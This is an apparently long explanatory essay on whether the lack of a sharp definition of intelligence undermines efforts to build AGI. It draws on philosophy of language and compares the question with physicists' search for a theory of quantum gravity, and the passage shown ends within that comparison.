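# Does the Lack of a Sharp Definition of Intelligence Undermine Research That Aims to Replicate It?

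## Deciding which objection is being made

In artificial intelligence (AI), a branch of computer science, researchers try to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. Many work on one ability at a time, such as recognising speech or playing chess, while others want to reproduce intelligence as a whole. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, described its ultimate aim in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans do. People now call this goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, though accounts of the exact standard differ. Replicating intelligence in this sense means reproducing an ability, not copying a brain. McCarthy thought researchers were free to use methods that nobody has observed in people,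 and he doubted that anyone was serious about imitating every peculiarity of the human mind.

AI research began without a definition of intelligence and still has no agreed one. The proposal for its founding workshop in 1956 rested on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Those descriptions were to come from the research, and the proposal itself did not define intelligence. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes this omission to the proposal's practical purpose of raising money. Half a century later, McCarthy considered whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that did not depend on human intelligence, and answered "Not yet". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, called it a fundamental problem of the field that "nobody really knows what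 intelligence is".

Critics treat admissions like these as fatal, while defenders consider them ordinary. Much of the disagreement arises because "you can't even define it" combines several objections, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

### Definitions and theories

People have used three kinds of definition for gold at one time or another. A *sharp definition* gives necessary and sufficient conditions that decide every case, including the doubtful ones. For example, gold is the element whose atoms have 79 protons. A *working definition* is a provisional statement of what a word will mean in a piece of research. "A heavy, yellow, malleable metal" would have been good enough for a goldsmith. An *operational definition* ties the word to a test or measuring procedure. For example, a metal counts as gold if nitric acid doesn't affect it. Anyone can run that test in a minute,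 but platinum also passes it.

A definition settles what a word covers, while a *theory* explains why the thing behaves as it does, such as why gold resists acid and why it bends. People mined and traded gold for thousands of years without a proper theory of it. The sharp definition also had to wait for the theory, since nobody could have stated it before physicists knew about protons. Under the scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), this is a *real* definition, which requires investigating the thing itself, whereas a *nominal* definition requires investigating only what the word means and how people use it. Demanding a real definition of intelligence before the research may start means demanding one of its results in advance. It is fair to ask for a nominal definition that is clear enough to show what the researchers are talking about.

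Intelligence has many working definitions. McCarthy, in the same document in which he said "Not yet", called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". There are operational definitions too. Luke Muehlhauser (2013), in *What is AGI?*, collects several, including the coffee test, which a robot passes if it can go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, mention another from a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which measured AGI by whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. That test is very exact, but it doesn't explain what intelligence is. As for theory, McCarthy thought researchers understood some of the mechanisms of intelligence and not others. So only the sharp definition is plainly missing, and the dispute is over how much that matters.

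### The argument written out

In *But how do you define "intelligence"?*, Robinson (2018) reports that his title is the question he hears most often when he talks about AI, and that people always ask it dismissively. He takes them to imply that no answer is possible, and perhaps also that AI research is therefore "misdirected, hopeless" and a display of human arrogance. He was surprised to hear it from AI researchers too, sometimes to belittle DeepMind's work on more general systems. One person's blog post is weak evidence of how common the attitude is, but named critics have published similar remarks. Hanna and Bender write that AGI "famously lacks a precise meaning". Pat Hayes, a past president of the field's main professional association, refused to estimate when human-level AI would arrive because he did not accept the notion "as meaningful".

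Critics rarely spell the reasoning out. Set down in steps, it would go something like this:

1. Nobody can give a sharp definition of intelligence.
2. Where nobody can define a word sharply, nobody knows what it stands for.
3. People who do not know what a word stands for cannot work towards the thing, or recognise it if they get there.
4. Researchers who try to replicate intelligence believe that they are working towards it.
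5. So those researchers are deluded.

Some people who argue for the first step reject the last. Loukides (2022), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, holds that intelligence has no single definition and shouldn't have one. He also thinks that the people building large AI models are doing sound engineering against well-defined benchmarks, and that whether the result counts as general intelligence is a side issue. Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is.*, is harsher about the word and says that computer scientists who use it are relying on intuition. But he calls *artificial* intelligence a perfectly good technical topic, and his target is the argument that AI threatens human survival.

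Step 1 also needs amending. As Robinson points out, it is literally false, because Legg and Hutter went on to publish an entirely precise mathematical definition. Anyone can make a definition precise by stipulation, which means announcing what a word will mean from now on, whether or not that matches what it meant before. The critics say the field lacks a sharp definition that fits what people were already talking about and that other researchers accept. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a middle course called *explication*, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose, keeping only its central uses. An explication can be good for one purpose and poor for another, so having one does not end the argument. Both sides can grant step 1 if it is amended to "nobody has a sharp definition that the field accepts".

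That leaves steps 2 and 3 to carry the argument, and they contain four separate claims.

### Four claims in one question

Hayes's refusal is a claim that the word has no subject matter. If he is right, "this program is more intelligent than that one" and "we are halfway to AGI" convey no information. The programs would still play chess and translate French, but their makers would need to describe them some other way. People often slide into this strong claim from the weaker one that the word has too many meanings. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes the weaker claim about AGI, arguing that the term lacks a single shared referent, meaning one thing that all its users pick out. He compares definitions based on levels of performance, a battery of psychological measures, and how efficiently a system learns new skills, and concludes that they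 are three quantities, not three estimates of one. A speaker can resolve this ambiguity by saying which meaning is intended, but that is not possible if the word has no meaning at all.

Another objection is that researchers cannot aim at replicating intelligence without a clear definition of it. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, gives a careful version, arguing that concepts determine what a science has to explain, what counts as evidence and how to measure progress. Without a clear enough concept of intelligence, evaluations risk becoming scattered across tasks and research groups, so that results stop building on one another. Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, likewise holds that a definition gives the research its objective, and that the definitions now in use are incompatible. If the strongest form of this objection is right, the research may still produce useful results,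 or even reach its goal by luck, but nobody has grounds for choosing one line of work over another as more likely to lead there. Neither Nguyen nor Wang goes that far. Wang offers his own definition, and Nguyen, who thinks a universal definition is probably unrealistic, settles for a list of commonly acknowledged features such as learning, planning and reasoning.

Another objection is that nobody could tell when researchers had reached the goal. In 2023 a team claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, a language model. In the dispute that followed, as Aguilera Briones describes it, people largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether that counted as general intelligence. Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour, though they cautioned that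 some simple trick might do the job instead. Machines overtook the best human players in the 1990s, and hardly anyone concluded that researchers had reached that core. If nobody can recognise when the goal has been reached, an announcement of AGI means little unless the speaker names the test, and a contract or law that depends on the word will be hard to apply. The research is less affected, because a group can improve its systems for years by measures that everybody accepts while nobody has settled what score would be enough. McCarthy would have expected this, since he denied that "Is this machine intelligent?" was a yes-or-no question.

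The last claim is that there is nothing to replicate. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, comes close to it when he calls a machine smarter than humans that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, make the narrower claim that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. The damage to the research would depend on how much the claim denies. If intelligence is a loose bundle of abilities rather than one thing, engineers can still build those abilities one at a time, and only people looking for a single underlying ingredient have wasted their effort. The whole project would fail if people had no such abilities in any sense, but that is very hard to believe, since people can do algebra.

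The lack of a definition gives this last claim almost no support. We can define a perpetual motion machine exactly, though nobody can build one, and gold existed before anyone could define it. To show that there is nothing to replicate, a critic needs facts about minds or machines, which Goldfeder and colleagues try to provide. The claim also conflicts with Hayes's. Denying that general intelligence exists requires knowing roughly what it would be, so a critic cannot say that a word means nothing and also that the same word names something unreal.

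"Deluded" is therefore harsher than most of the objection justifies. A deluded person keeps a false belief despite plain evidence against it. Researchers would be deluded if there were nothing to replicate and they had good reason to know it. If the word "intelligence" were meaningless, they would be confused, because they would think they were saying something when they were not. If they could not aim at their goal, they would be misdirected, which was Robinson's word for the charge. If nobody could recognise the goal, the fault would lie with those who claim to have reached it or give a date for reaching it.

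### Muehlhauser's reply

The best-known short answer to the objection is *What is Intelligence?* (Muehlhauser 2013). Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, grants that precise definitions are important but denies that they have to come first. He quotes the physicist Milan Ćirković, who says that formal definitions usually arrive at the end of the original research in a field. Ćirković gives the example of number, which mathematicians could not define properly, by today's standards, until they had worked out axiomatic set theory in the twentieth century. By then they had proved a great deal about numbers.

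Muehlhauser's example is the self-driving car, a phrase that people have defined vaguely and in various ways since the 1930s. He asks whether it covers a car that follows a buried cable, or a modified 1955 Studebaker that braked for obstacles by itself but needed every turn programmed in advance. In 1995 a car called Navlab crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2 per cent of the trip. The winners of a 2007 contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, finished an urban course while obeying the traffic laws. By the time he wrote, Google's car had covered more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, but it still struggled with snow. Sensible people could disagree about which of these cars was the first to qualify. Engineers made progress without settling that question, and Muehlhauser sees little sign that the vagueness held them back.

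This is a good reply to step 3, and the car is a better example than number because people set out to build it. But much of the reply's force depends on a footnote, where Muehlhauser notes that the engineers had exact measures throughout, such as accident rates and the share of the time a car could run unassisted, and could see the figures improve. They had plenty of operational definitions, though no sharp one, and they had all seen somebody drive. The example therefore supports the claim that a project can do without a sharp definition when it has familiar instances to copy and measures that track the goal. Muehlhauser says AI researchers have many precise measures too, but concedes that it is difficult to know how much each contributes towards AGI. A critic should focus on that concession, because there was little doubt that fewer crashes meant a better self-driving car.

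He also concedes that a term that carries no information is useless and that he owes the reader at least a rough account of what he means, which he gives. In *What is AGI?*, published two months later, he recounts the chess story himself as a lesson in humility and says he expects to pick a new working definition as AGI draws nearer. The two posts argue that researchers can aim at intelligence without a sharp definition, but partly concede that they may have trouble recognising when they have achieved it. They do little to answer the doubt that there is a single thing to aim at. The same is true of a newer version of the reply, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It points out that humans made fire before they understood combustion, but those humans already had fire to observe.

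The way the four claims depend on one another determines the order in which to check them. The first question is whether the word "intelligence" refers to anything, because if it doesn't, there is nothing to aim at, reach or deny. The second is whether people can pursue something they have identified but not defined. The evidence on this comes from other sciences, including physicists' search for a theory of quantum gravity, which defenders often cite. If people can, the third question is whether there is one thing to pursue and whether it has a boundary. The question of whether researchers could recognise success comes last, because a test for a goal can be no better than people's understanding of the goal.

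## Checking whether the subject can be identified without a definition

The objection that nobody can look for what they cannot define is at least as old as Plato's *Meno*, written around 385 BC. In the dialogue, Socrates says he does not know what virtue is, and Meno tries to define it for him. Meno proposes that virtue is the ability to rule over others, but has to admit that children and slaves can be virtuous without ruling anybody and that some rulers are unjust. After three failed definitions, he asks how Socrates can search for something when he does not know at all what it is, and, in the translation that Haslanger uses in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, "how will you know that this is the thing you did not know?" Step 3 of the critics' argument combines the same two doubts, about aiming at a thing and about recognising it.

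Socrates restates the point as a dilemma. Nobody needs to search for what they already know, and nobody can search for what they don't know, because they wouldn't know what to look for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Plato: Meno* explains his reply, which is that people are often between complete knowledge and complete ignorance. He demonstrates this by asking a slave who has never studied geometry to find a square with twice the area of a given one. The slave first doubles the length of the sides, sees that this makes the area four times as large, and with a lot of prompting arrives at a square whose side is the diagonal of the original square. Plato suggests that the slave is remembering what his soul learned before birth, but the reply doesn't depend on this. The slave didn't know the answer, but he could tell a wrong answer from a right one because he knew what area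 the square had to have.

In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach gave the name "Socratic fallacy" to the demand that definitions come first. *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge* (Wolfsdorf, 2004) describes the fallacy as combining the belief that people cannot know they are using a word correctly unless they can give a general criterion for it with the belief that examples are no help in finding out what the word means. Geach answered that we "know heaps of things" without being able to define the terms we use to express them. If people broadly agree about when to apply a word, they can look for a criterion that fits, and if they agree on a criterion, they can use it to check examples. Geach added that if they agree on neither, they cannot tell whether they even mean the same thing, and any benefit they get from the discussion is accidental.

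Scholars still argue about whether Socrates held the view that Geach criticised. Wolfsdorf thinks he did, and *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* (1998) defends the view as a harmless consequence of Plato's theory of knowledge. That may be so if knowledge is very demanding, but researchers can make a lot of progress with true beliefs, as the slave did. Other scholars think Socrates needed definitions only for the doubtful cases. In another dialogue, for example, Euthyphro is prosecuting his father over the death of a labourer who had killed a slave. The father had tied the labourer up and left him in a ditch, where he died. Familiar examples of holy and unholy acts do not settle whether the father did wrong.

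This milder principle fits the dispute about AI well. Nobody needs a definition to know that a person solving an equation is using intelligence and a puddle is not. Most people would also deny intelligence to bacteria and, as Wang notes, to an ordinary computer program that sorts a list. That is enough agreement to pass Geach's test. But advanced machines, like the case of Euthyphro's father, fall outside the agreed examples, so people who agree about equations and puddles can still disagree about these machines.

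### Fixing a word by pointing

Geach's argument shows that people can know examples without knowing a definition. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how examples can also settle what a word stands for before anyone can state the thing's nature. This is called *reference fixing*, and it can also be done with a description that doesn't state the thing's nature. In Kripke's example, a speaker points to some items and uses "gold" for whatever substance all or nearly all of them are made of.

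In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) describes a speaker who points to a glass and announces that "water" is the name of this liquid. Something then counts as water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. The speaker does not have to know what makes two samples the same liquid. Putnam calls being the same liquid a theoretical relation, and finding out whether it holds may take any amount of scientific work. The speaker does assume that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what other people call water. If it turns out to contain gin, the speaker will withdraw the definition.

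Putnam then imagines a planet called Twin Earth, where the lakes and seas hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. An Englishman and his exact double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts about what they drank. Even so, Putnam says, the Englishman's word "water" stood for H2O and his double's stood for XYZ, just as their words did in 1950. If an Englishman had come across XYZ in 1750 and called it water, he would have made a mistake that later chemists could correct.

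If Putnam is right, step 2 of the critics' argument is false, because people in 1750 could not define water sharply and the word still stood for something. His account has opponents. According to *Externalism without Essentialism*, Kripke's belief that natural kinds have essences is refuted by how scientists actually classify things, and Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth depends on that belief. But the case against step 2 doesn't need that verdict. It needs only the fact that people in 1750 could talk about water, which hardly anyone would deny.

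Somebody could introduce "intelligence" in the same way, as whatever it is about these people that lets them do algebra, learn languages and plan journeys. A machine would then be intelligent if it had the same ability. But "the same ability" is much less clear than "the same liquid". A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person, but whether it has the same ability as a person depends on whether the method matters as well as the result. Chemists eventually found out what makes two liquids the same, but psychologists and computer scientists may not find out what makes two abilities the same.

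### Which shared feature?

Pointing is also ambiguous. Somebody who points to a horse is pointing to a mammal, a vertebrate and perhaps a pet, so it is unclear whether a new word stands for horses or for all mammals. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker might be naming the animal as a horse or as a mammal.

Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, reviews several attempts to solve the qua problem. Kim Sterelny, who named the problem, suggested that the speaker must have some idea of what the animals can do and be able to tell them reliably from other things. Richard Miller objected that a person who can pick out kangaroos is also picking out hopping marsupials and tourist attractions. He suggested instead that the animal gives the speaker this ability by being a kangaroo, and that this settles what the word means.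 Jutronić replies that the animal is also a marsupial, so the cause does not determine which of the two the word means. Sterelny and Michael Devitt also explored a compromise in which the speaker must think of the thing under some general heading such as "animal". This brings back part of the description that the causal theory was meant to do without. Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, agree that pointing and its causal history cannot single out one referent, and appeal instead to relevant future theorists.

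This problem is serious for intelligence, because people who solve equations also have brains, bodies, feelings and childhoods, and they solve other problems too. Anyone who wants to reproduce what they have must decide which of these to leave out. Wang illustrates the choice by describing a person and a computer with the same three sequences: what each perceives, the internal states it goes through, and what it does. A working definition of AI specifies how the computer's sequences should resemble the person's. Researchers who want to simulate the brain require a match in all three, whereas someone interested only in behaviour would ignore the internal states. Both can point to the same mathematician as what they are trying to reproduce, but they will build different machines.

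The compromise that Devitt and Sterelny explored therefore seems right here, but it requires the defender to concede that examples alone are not enough. They can identify the subject only with a rough description attached, such as McCarthy's, which was about achieving goals. This is far less than a sharp definition, but a researcher who refuses to give even a rough description has not said what the examples are examples of.

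Even then, the examples may have no single nature in common. Longy points out in *Do we need two notions of natural kind* that until the 1860s people used "jade" just like the name of one natural substance. It then turned out that the word covered two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, as it still does. Longy's solution is to distinguish scientific kinds from common ones. Nobody concluded that jade did not exist, or that carvers and dealers had been talking nonsense. But anyone who wanted to make jade in a laboratory would have to decide which mineral to make, and success with one would not help them find the formula of the other.

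Intelligence could turn out like water, like jade or like phlogiston, the nonexistent substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. The phlogiston outcome seems unlikely if "intelligence" is a name for abilities that people visibly have, but it is a real possibility if the word is supposed to name a single hidden cause of those abilities. The jade outcome is harder to dismiss, and Aguilera Briones describes something close to it when he finds three quantities under the name "AGI". It would mean that researchers had been calling several goals by one name, and each group would need to say which goal it had in mind.

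### Words with no common feature

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that the things many useful words refer to share no underlying nature of the kind Putnam was looking for. His example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) is "game". Board games, card games, ball games and a child throwing a ball against a wall have no single feature in common that makes them all games. Some involve winning and losing, but patience has no opponent and the child is not competing with anyone. Chess and tennis both take skill, but the skills are very different. Wittgenstein compared these similarities to those among members of a family, some of whom may have the same nose and others the same walk, with no feature common to them all. We teach people the word by describing some games and adding "this *and similar things*", and they go on to use it well.

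If intelligence is like this, then calming a frightened child, proving a theorem and finding the way home in fog are all examples of it, but they share no essential ingredient. The word would still have a subject matter, so step 2 would fail again. People design new games without a definition of "game", and engineers could likewise build machines that resembled us in more and more of the relevant ways. But they could not discover by experiment that a strange new machine was intelligent, as chemists discovered what water was, and at some point people would have to decide whether the resemblance was close enough.

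That last feature is a drawback, because almost anything resembles almost anything else in some respect. The calculator resembles a mathematician in that both do sums. Wittgenstein explains how a word can work without a definition, but not which resemblances matter, so the qua problem returns in another form. He also does not show that intelligence is such a family. He advised looking to see whether the cases have something in common, and nobody had properly checked what different samples of jade had in common until chemists had the means.

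### Doing without the word

Karl Popper went further than any of these philosophers and thought that sciences should not try to begin from definitions at all. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he discusses the sentence "a puppy is a young dog". We can read it from left to right, as an answer to "what is a puppy?", or from right to left, as an answer to "what shall we call a young dog?" The first reading seems to tell us something about the nature of puppies, while the second only introduces a short label for a longer one. Popper held that scientific definitions work from right to left, so scientists could drop all of them and lose only brevity, not information. He also pointed out that definitions cannot make a whole language precise, because each one uses other words that need defining too. Geologists do not worry about how high a heap of sand must be to count as a dune. When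 the height matters, they say "dunes between 4 and 30 feet high".

If definitions are only abbreviations, as Popper thought, a researcher should be able to restate any claim about intelligence without using the word. Anyone can use this test to check the charge that such a claim is meaningless.

Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends replacing a disputed word with a description of what is meant by it, as in the party game Taboo, where players have to get a partner to say "baseball" without using words such as "bat" or "pitch". *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, a chapter of the ebook *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, uses his example of two people arguing over whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Once they explain that one means vibrations in the air and the other an experience in somebody's head, they find that they agree about what happens in the forest. The chapter then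 applies the method to intelligence. It starts from Legg and Hutter's idea of achieving goals in a wide range of environments, but notes that ten billion dollars would help anyone achieve their goals without making them more intelligent. It therefore divides success by the resources used, and arrives at "efficient cross-domain optimization". Readers who dislike that as a definition of intelligence can still discuss efficient cross-domain optimization without calling it intelligence.

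This is a good answer to Hayes, who found the notion of human-level AI meaningless and would not predict when it would arrive. Someone could instead ask him when a machine will be able to learn any office job as quickly as a new employee. He might still decline to guess, but he could hardly say he did not understand the question. The claim that the word has no subject matter would work only against researchers who could not offer such a substitute, and most can offer several.

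The substitute terms "cross-domain" and "optimization" have unclear cases of their own, and it is hard to say how anyone would count domains. They may also leave out what the listener cared about. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier once argued on a panel that no machine could be intelligent because it was just a machine. Yudkowsky asked him whether that would apply to a program that rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology and flew to Alpha Centauri. If Lanier had replied that such a program would be powerful but that intelligence was something else, the substitution would have clarified their disagreement without settling it.

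### Replacing the concept

Carnap's method of explication is for people who want to keep the word and improve its meaning. In a 1950 book on probability, he set four requirements for the new concept. It must be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases. It must have exact rules of use that connect it with other scientific concepts. It must be fruitful, meaning that scientists can use it to state many general laws. And it should be as simple as the other three requirements allow. To show how a new concept can give up some similarity, Carnap used the example of "fish", which once included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them, because the narrower one was more fruitful. Carnap thought people should ask whether an explication is satisfactory, and more so than its rivals. He saw little sense in asking whether it is right or wrong, since the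 old concept was inexact to begin with.

Exactness is the easiest of the four to achieve. Carnap mentioned psychologists who defined a quantity by an exact description of a test, found no laws connecting the scores with anything else, and abandoned the concept. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but has nothing to do with intelligence.

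Chen checks six existing definitions against the four requirements, looking for one that would allow a fair comparison of people with machines. He finds something wrong with each.

| Intelligence as | One of Chen's objections |
|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | It leaves out animals, infants and anyone who cannot take the test |
| Solving complex problems | "Complex" has no exact meaning, and a problem that is hard for one solver is easy for another |
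| Maximising reward | A laundry robot could dirty clean clothes in order to wash them again |
| Adapting to the environment | Viruses and tardigrades adapt very well |
| Learning efficiently | Children often learn better than adults, so people would become less intelligent as they grew up |
| Predicting | A weather forecasting system would count as intelligent |

His objections vary in strength. The one about children assumes that they learn everything better than adults do, which is doubtful. Even so, the exact definitions tend to miss clear cases or include things that nobody calls intelligent, and the ones that sound right tend to depend on words as vague as "intelligence". This pattern is consistent both with intelligence being a family of similar things and with nobody having yet found the right definition.

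Chen proposes that intelligence is the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. This excludes the weather system, which does not benefit from its forecasts. He says it also means that the AI systems now in commercial use are not truly intelligent. But his criticism of the problem-solving definition may also apply to his own. He imagines a man inside a very strong and fast robot, who can solve more problems than before without being any cleverer. The same man could also benefit more from the same predictions. Chen would test people and machines in simulated worlds that give them equal physical abilities, but then the test removes the effect of physical ability, which the definition should have done. He argues that the definition is fruitful because it would be easy to test, but Carnap's standard for fruitfulness was that a concept should lead to laws, and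 nobody has yet found any using this definition.

Wang, who applies the same four requirements, explains that they have not produced agreement because they conflict with one another and each researcher decides how much weight to give them. He prefers to define intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. In a survey that Chen cites, 56 per cent of the experts who replied endorsed this definition. That was more than endorsed any of the other eight definitions, but far short of the consensus critics ask for.

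Chen also assumes that one concept should serve for both people and machines. Carnap, by contrast, found that people who argued about what probability really was had been talking about two things, the degree to which evidence supports a belief and the long-run frequency of an event. He thought that no broader concept covered both, so he gave them different names and asked people to say which one they meant. He did not conclude that "probability" was meaningless or that either side should stop work.

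## Testing the comparison with quantum gravity

Defenders of AI research often point out that physicists have spent decades looking for a theory of quantum gravity without agreeing on what it has to be. Few people call those physicists deluded, so the defenders ask why researchers who want to replicate intelligence should be called that. Quantum gravity suits their purpose better than water or fire, because people could observe water and fire long before they had a theory of either, while nobody has yet seen the theory that the physicists want. To judge the comparison, we need to know how loose the physicists' goal is and what makes their search reasonable anyway.

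### Why physicists want the theory

Modern physics has two basic theories. Einstein's general relativity describes gravity as the curving of space and time by matter and energy. Quantum theory describes matter and the other forces, such as electromagnetism. The philosopher of physics Karen Crowther (2025) explains in *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?* that physicists take both theories to apply to everything. In practice, they rarely need both at once. They use general relativity for planets and galaxies, where quantum effects are tiny, and quantum theory for atoms and particles, where gravity is too weak to matter.

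Both theories seem necessary when an enormous amount of energy occupies a tiny space, as at the centre of a black hole or in the first instants of the universe, where densities may reach 10⁹³ grams per cubic centimetre. But they describe spacetime in conflicting ways. In quantum field theory, the form of quantum theory that physicists use for particles and forces, spacetime is a fixed background, whereas in general relativity it changes in response to the matter and energy in it.

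Physicists estimate the size at which this conflict becomes serious by combining three constants. Newton's constant, G, measures the strength of gravity. The reduced Planck constant, ħ, sets the size of quantum effects, and c is the speed of light. Multiplying ħ by G cancels the kilograms in their units and leaves metres to the fifth power divided by seconds cubed. Dividing by c³ then cancels the seconds and leaves square metres, so the square root is a length:

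√(ħG/c³) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres

This is the Planck length. A proton is about 10²⁰ times as wide. Max Planck showed in 1899 that these three constants can be combined into a length in only one way, apart from multiplying by an ordinary number.

Crowther warns that dimensional analysis doesn't prove that anything new happens at the Planck length. Crowther's earlier paper, *Defining a crisis*, gives a more physical argument. A particle of mass m has a Compton wavelength, ħ/mc. Confining the particle to a smaller space than this takes enough energy to create another one like it, so physicists need quantum field theory to describe what happens. Its Schwarzschild radius is about Gm/c². Squeezing the particle into a smaller space than that would produce a black hole, so physicists need general relativity. Heavier particles have shorter Compton wavelengths and larger Schwarzschild radii. The two lengths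 are equal when the mass is √(ħc/G), about 10⁻⁵ grams, and both are then the Planck length. Physicists can ignore the Schwarzschild radius of something as light as an electron and the Compton wavelength of something as heavy as a planet.

Quantum theory began with experiments that existing physics could not explain, including measurements of the light given off by hot objects. The search for quantum gravity did not begin this way, since no experiment has contradicted general relativity or quantum field theory. In the Quanta Magazine interview *The Logic That Must Lie Behind a New Physics*, Crowther says that the wish for a consistent or unified picture of the world drives the search.

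### Where the direct methods fail

One direct method is to leave gravity as it is and treat only matter as quantum. Einstein's equations relate the curvature of spacetime to the matter and energy in it. A quantum particle may have no definite position, so physicists put an average over the possibilities into the equations. Richard Feynman described a thought experiment that casts doubt on this method. A particle takes one of two paths, and a centimetre-wide ball is moved up or down depending on which. If the particle is in a superposition, a quantum state that combines both paths, then the ball will be in a superposition of both positions. Its gravity should also be in a superposition, and could move a second ball. Feynman concluded that gravity must obey quantum rules too. According to Crowther, the consensus is that such arguments strongly suggest this but do not prove it. The mixed method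 also produces infinite quantities, and some physicists think it leads to paradoxes, but others are still working on versions of it.

The other direct method is to make gravity quantum in the way that physicists did with electromagnetism, but this gives a *non-renormalizable* theory. To calculate the probability of a particular outcome when particles collide, physicists add up everything that could happen in between, including exchanges of unlimited momentum, and the total often comes out infinite. As Crowther and Linnemann (2017) describe in *Renormalizability, fundamentality and a final theory*, physicists cut off the sum at some high energy and then absorb the infinite remainder into constants, such as the electron's charge, whose values they measure. A few constants are enough for electromagnetism. For gravity, physicists expect new infinities at each further stage of the calculation,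 which would require infinitely many constants. Nobody could do infinitely many experiments to measure them, so the theory predicts nothing near the Planck scale.

At much lower energies, the extra terms have effects too small to notice, and the same theory agrees with every present experimental test of gravity, as Crowther points out. These "low" energies include all those that physicists have studied, so physicists already have a usable quantum theory of gravity for ordinary conditions. They still lack one for the insides of black holes and the very early universe.

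### What physicists disagree about

In 1984 the physicist John Wheeler wrote that no question about quantum gravity was more difficult than "What is the question?" Crowther, who quotes him, thinks this is still the most difficult question.

Crowther's 2025 book gives a minimal description of the goal. The theory must describe the conditions in which both general relativity and quantum theory seem necessary, and somehow "take into account" the lessons of both. She admits that this is very imprecise. Describing those conditions isn't enough, because general relativity already does so in a sense. It predicts that spacetime curvature in a black hole becomes infinite, which most physicists regard as a fault in the theory.

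Physicists try to take the lessons of both quantum theory and general relativity into account in at least two ways. Most assume that quantum theory is fundamental and look for a quantum theory that has general relativity as an approximation. Others, including Roger Penrose, suspect that quantum theory needs changing too, in which case physicists need a new framework that has both theories as approximations. A theory that satisfied the majority might therefore seem incomplete to Penrose.

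Isham (1993), in *Prima Facie Questions in Quantum Gravity*, starts from an even broader description, under which the subject includes any attempt to construct a scheme where ideas from both theories "appear together in some way". He sorts the attempts into four types:

- apply quantum rules to general relativity itself, an approach that led to loop quantum gravity;
- start from quantum theory and force it to be compatible with general relativity;
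- find a quantum theory of something else that behaves like general relativity at low energies, as string theorists do by replacing point particles with tiny strings;
- start again from radically new ideas and obtain both theories as special cases.

Isham also asks whether the theory has to unify gravity with the other forces. String theorists aim to include all the forces, while followers of Abhay Ashtekar, whose work led to loop quantum gravity, thought a quantum theory of gravity alone was possible. Isham remarks that researchers often had trouble understanding what rival schools were trying to do, and that one person's "deep" problem could seem irrelevant to another.

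With so little data, physicists rely heavily on principles, but they disagree about how much authority each one has. Crowther distinguishes five roles that a principle can play. A *guide* helps physicists find a theory, though they may drop the principle later. Einstein used Mach's principle, which connects a body's inertia with the other matter in the universe, as a guide. Physicists build a *postulate* into a theory from the start, as with the constant speed of light in special relativity. A *criterion of acceptance* is a condition that a theory must normally meet before physicists accept it. A principle can also provide *confirmation*, if physicists become more confident in a theory on finding that it fits the principle. A *fallible constraint* is a feature that physicists would welcome but do not require, and Crowther suggests that the unification of all the forces may be one.

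Different schools can give the same principle different roles. Many physicists think a theory of quantum gravity should have *background independence*, which roughly means it should not presuppose a fixed spacetime. Researchers in loop quantum gravity put this principle at the centre of their work from the beginning. String theorists began with strings moving through a fixed background and have treated background independence as an eventual goal, which their opponents long considered a serious fault. The two sides also have no agreed definition of the principle. Crowther lists four attempts to state it formally and says that each has difficulties.

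Physicists and philosophers have a similar dispute over whether a theory of quantum gravity must hold at all energies. A theory that gives predictions at every energy, however high, is *UV-complete*, where "UV" stands for ultraviolet and refers to high energies and short distances. Many physicists think a theory of quantum gravity has to be UV-complete, but Crowther and Linnemann argue that it doesn't. A UV-complete theory can still be wrong, since Newton's mechanics gives predictions at every distance, however short, and many of them are false. They think a final theory of everything would need to be UV-complete, but a theory of quantum gravity only has to work at the Planck scale.

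If somebody found a theory that worked at the Planck scale but broke down at energies a thousand times higher, Crowther and Linnemann could accept it as a theory of quantum gravity, while physicists who insist on UV-completeness would say the search was not over. Both sides could agree on every equation and prediction and still disagree about whether anyone had reached the goal. People disagreed about GPT-4 in the same way.

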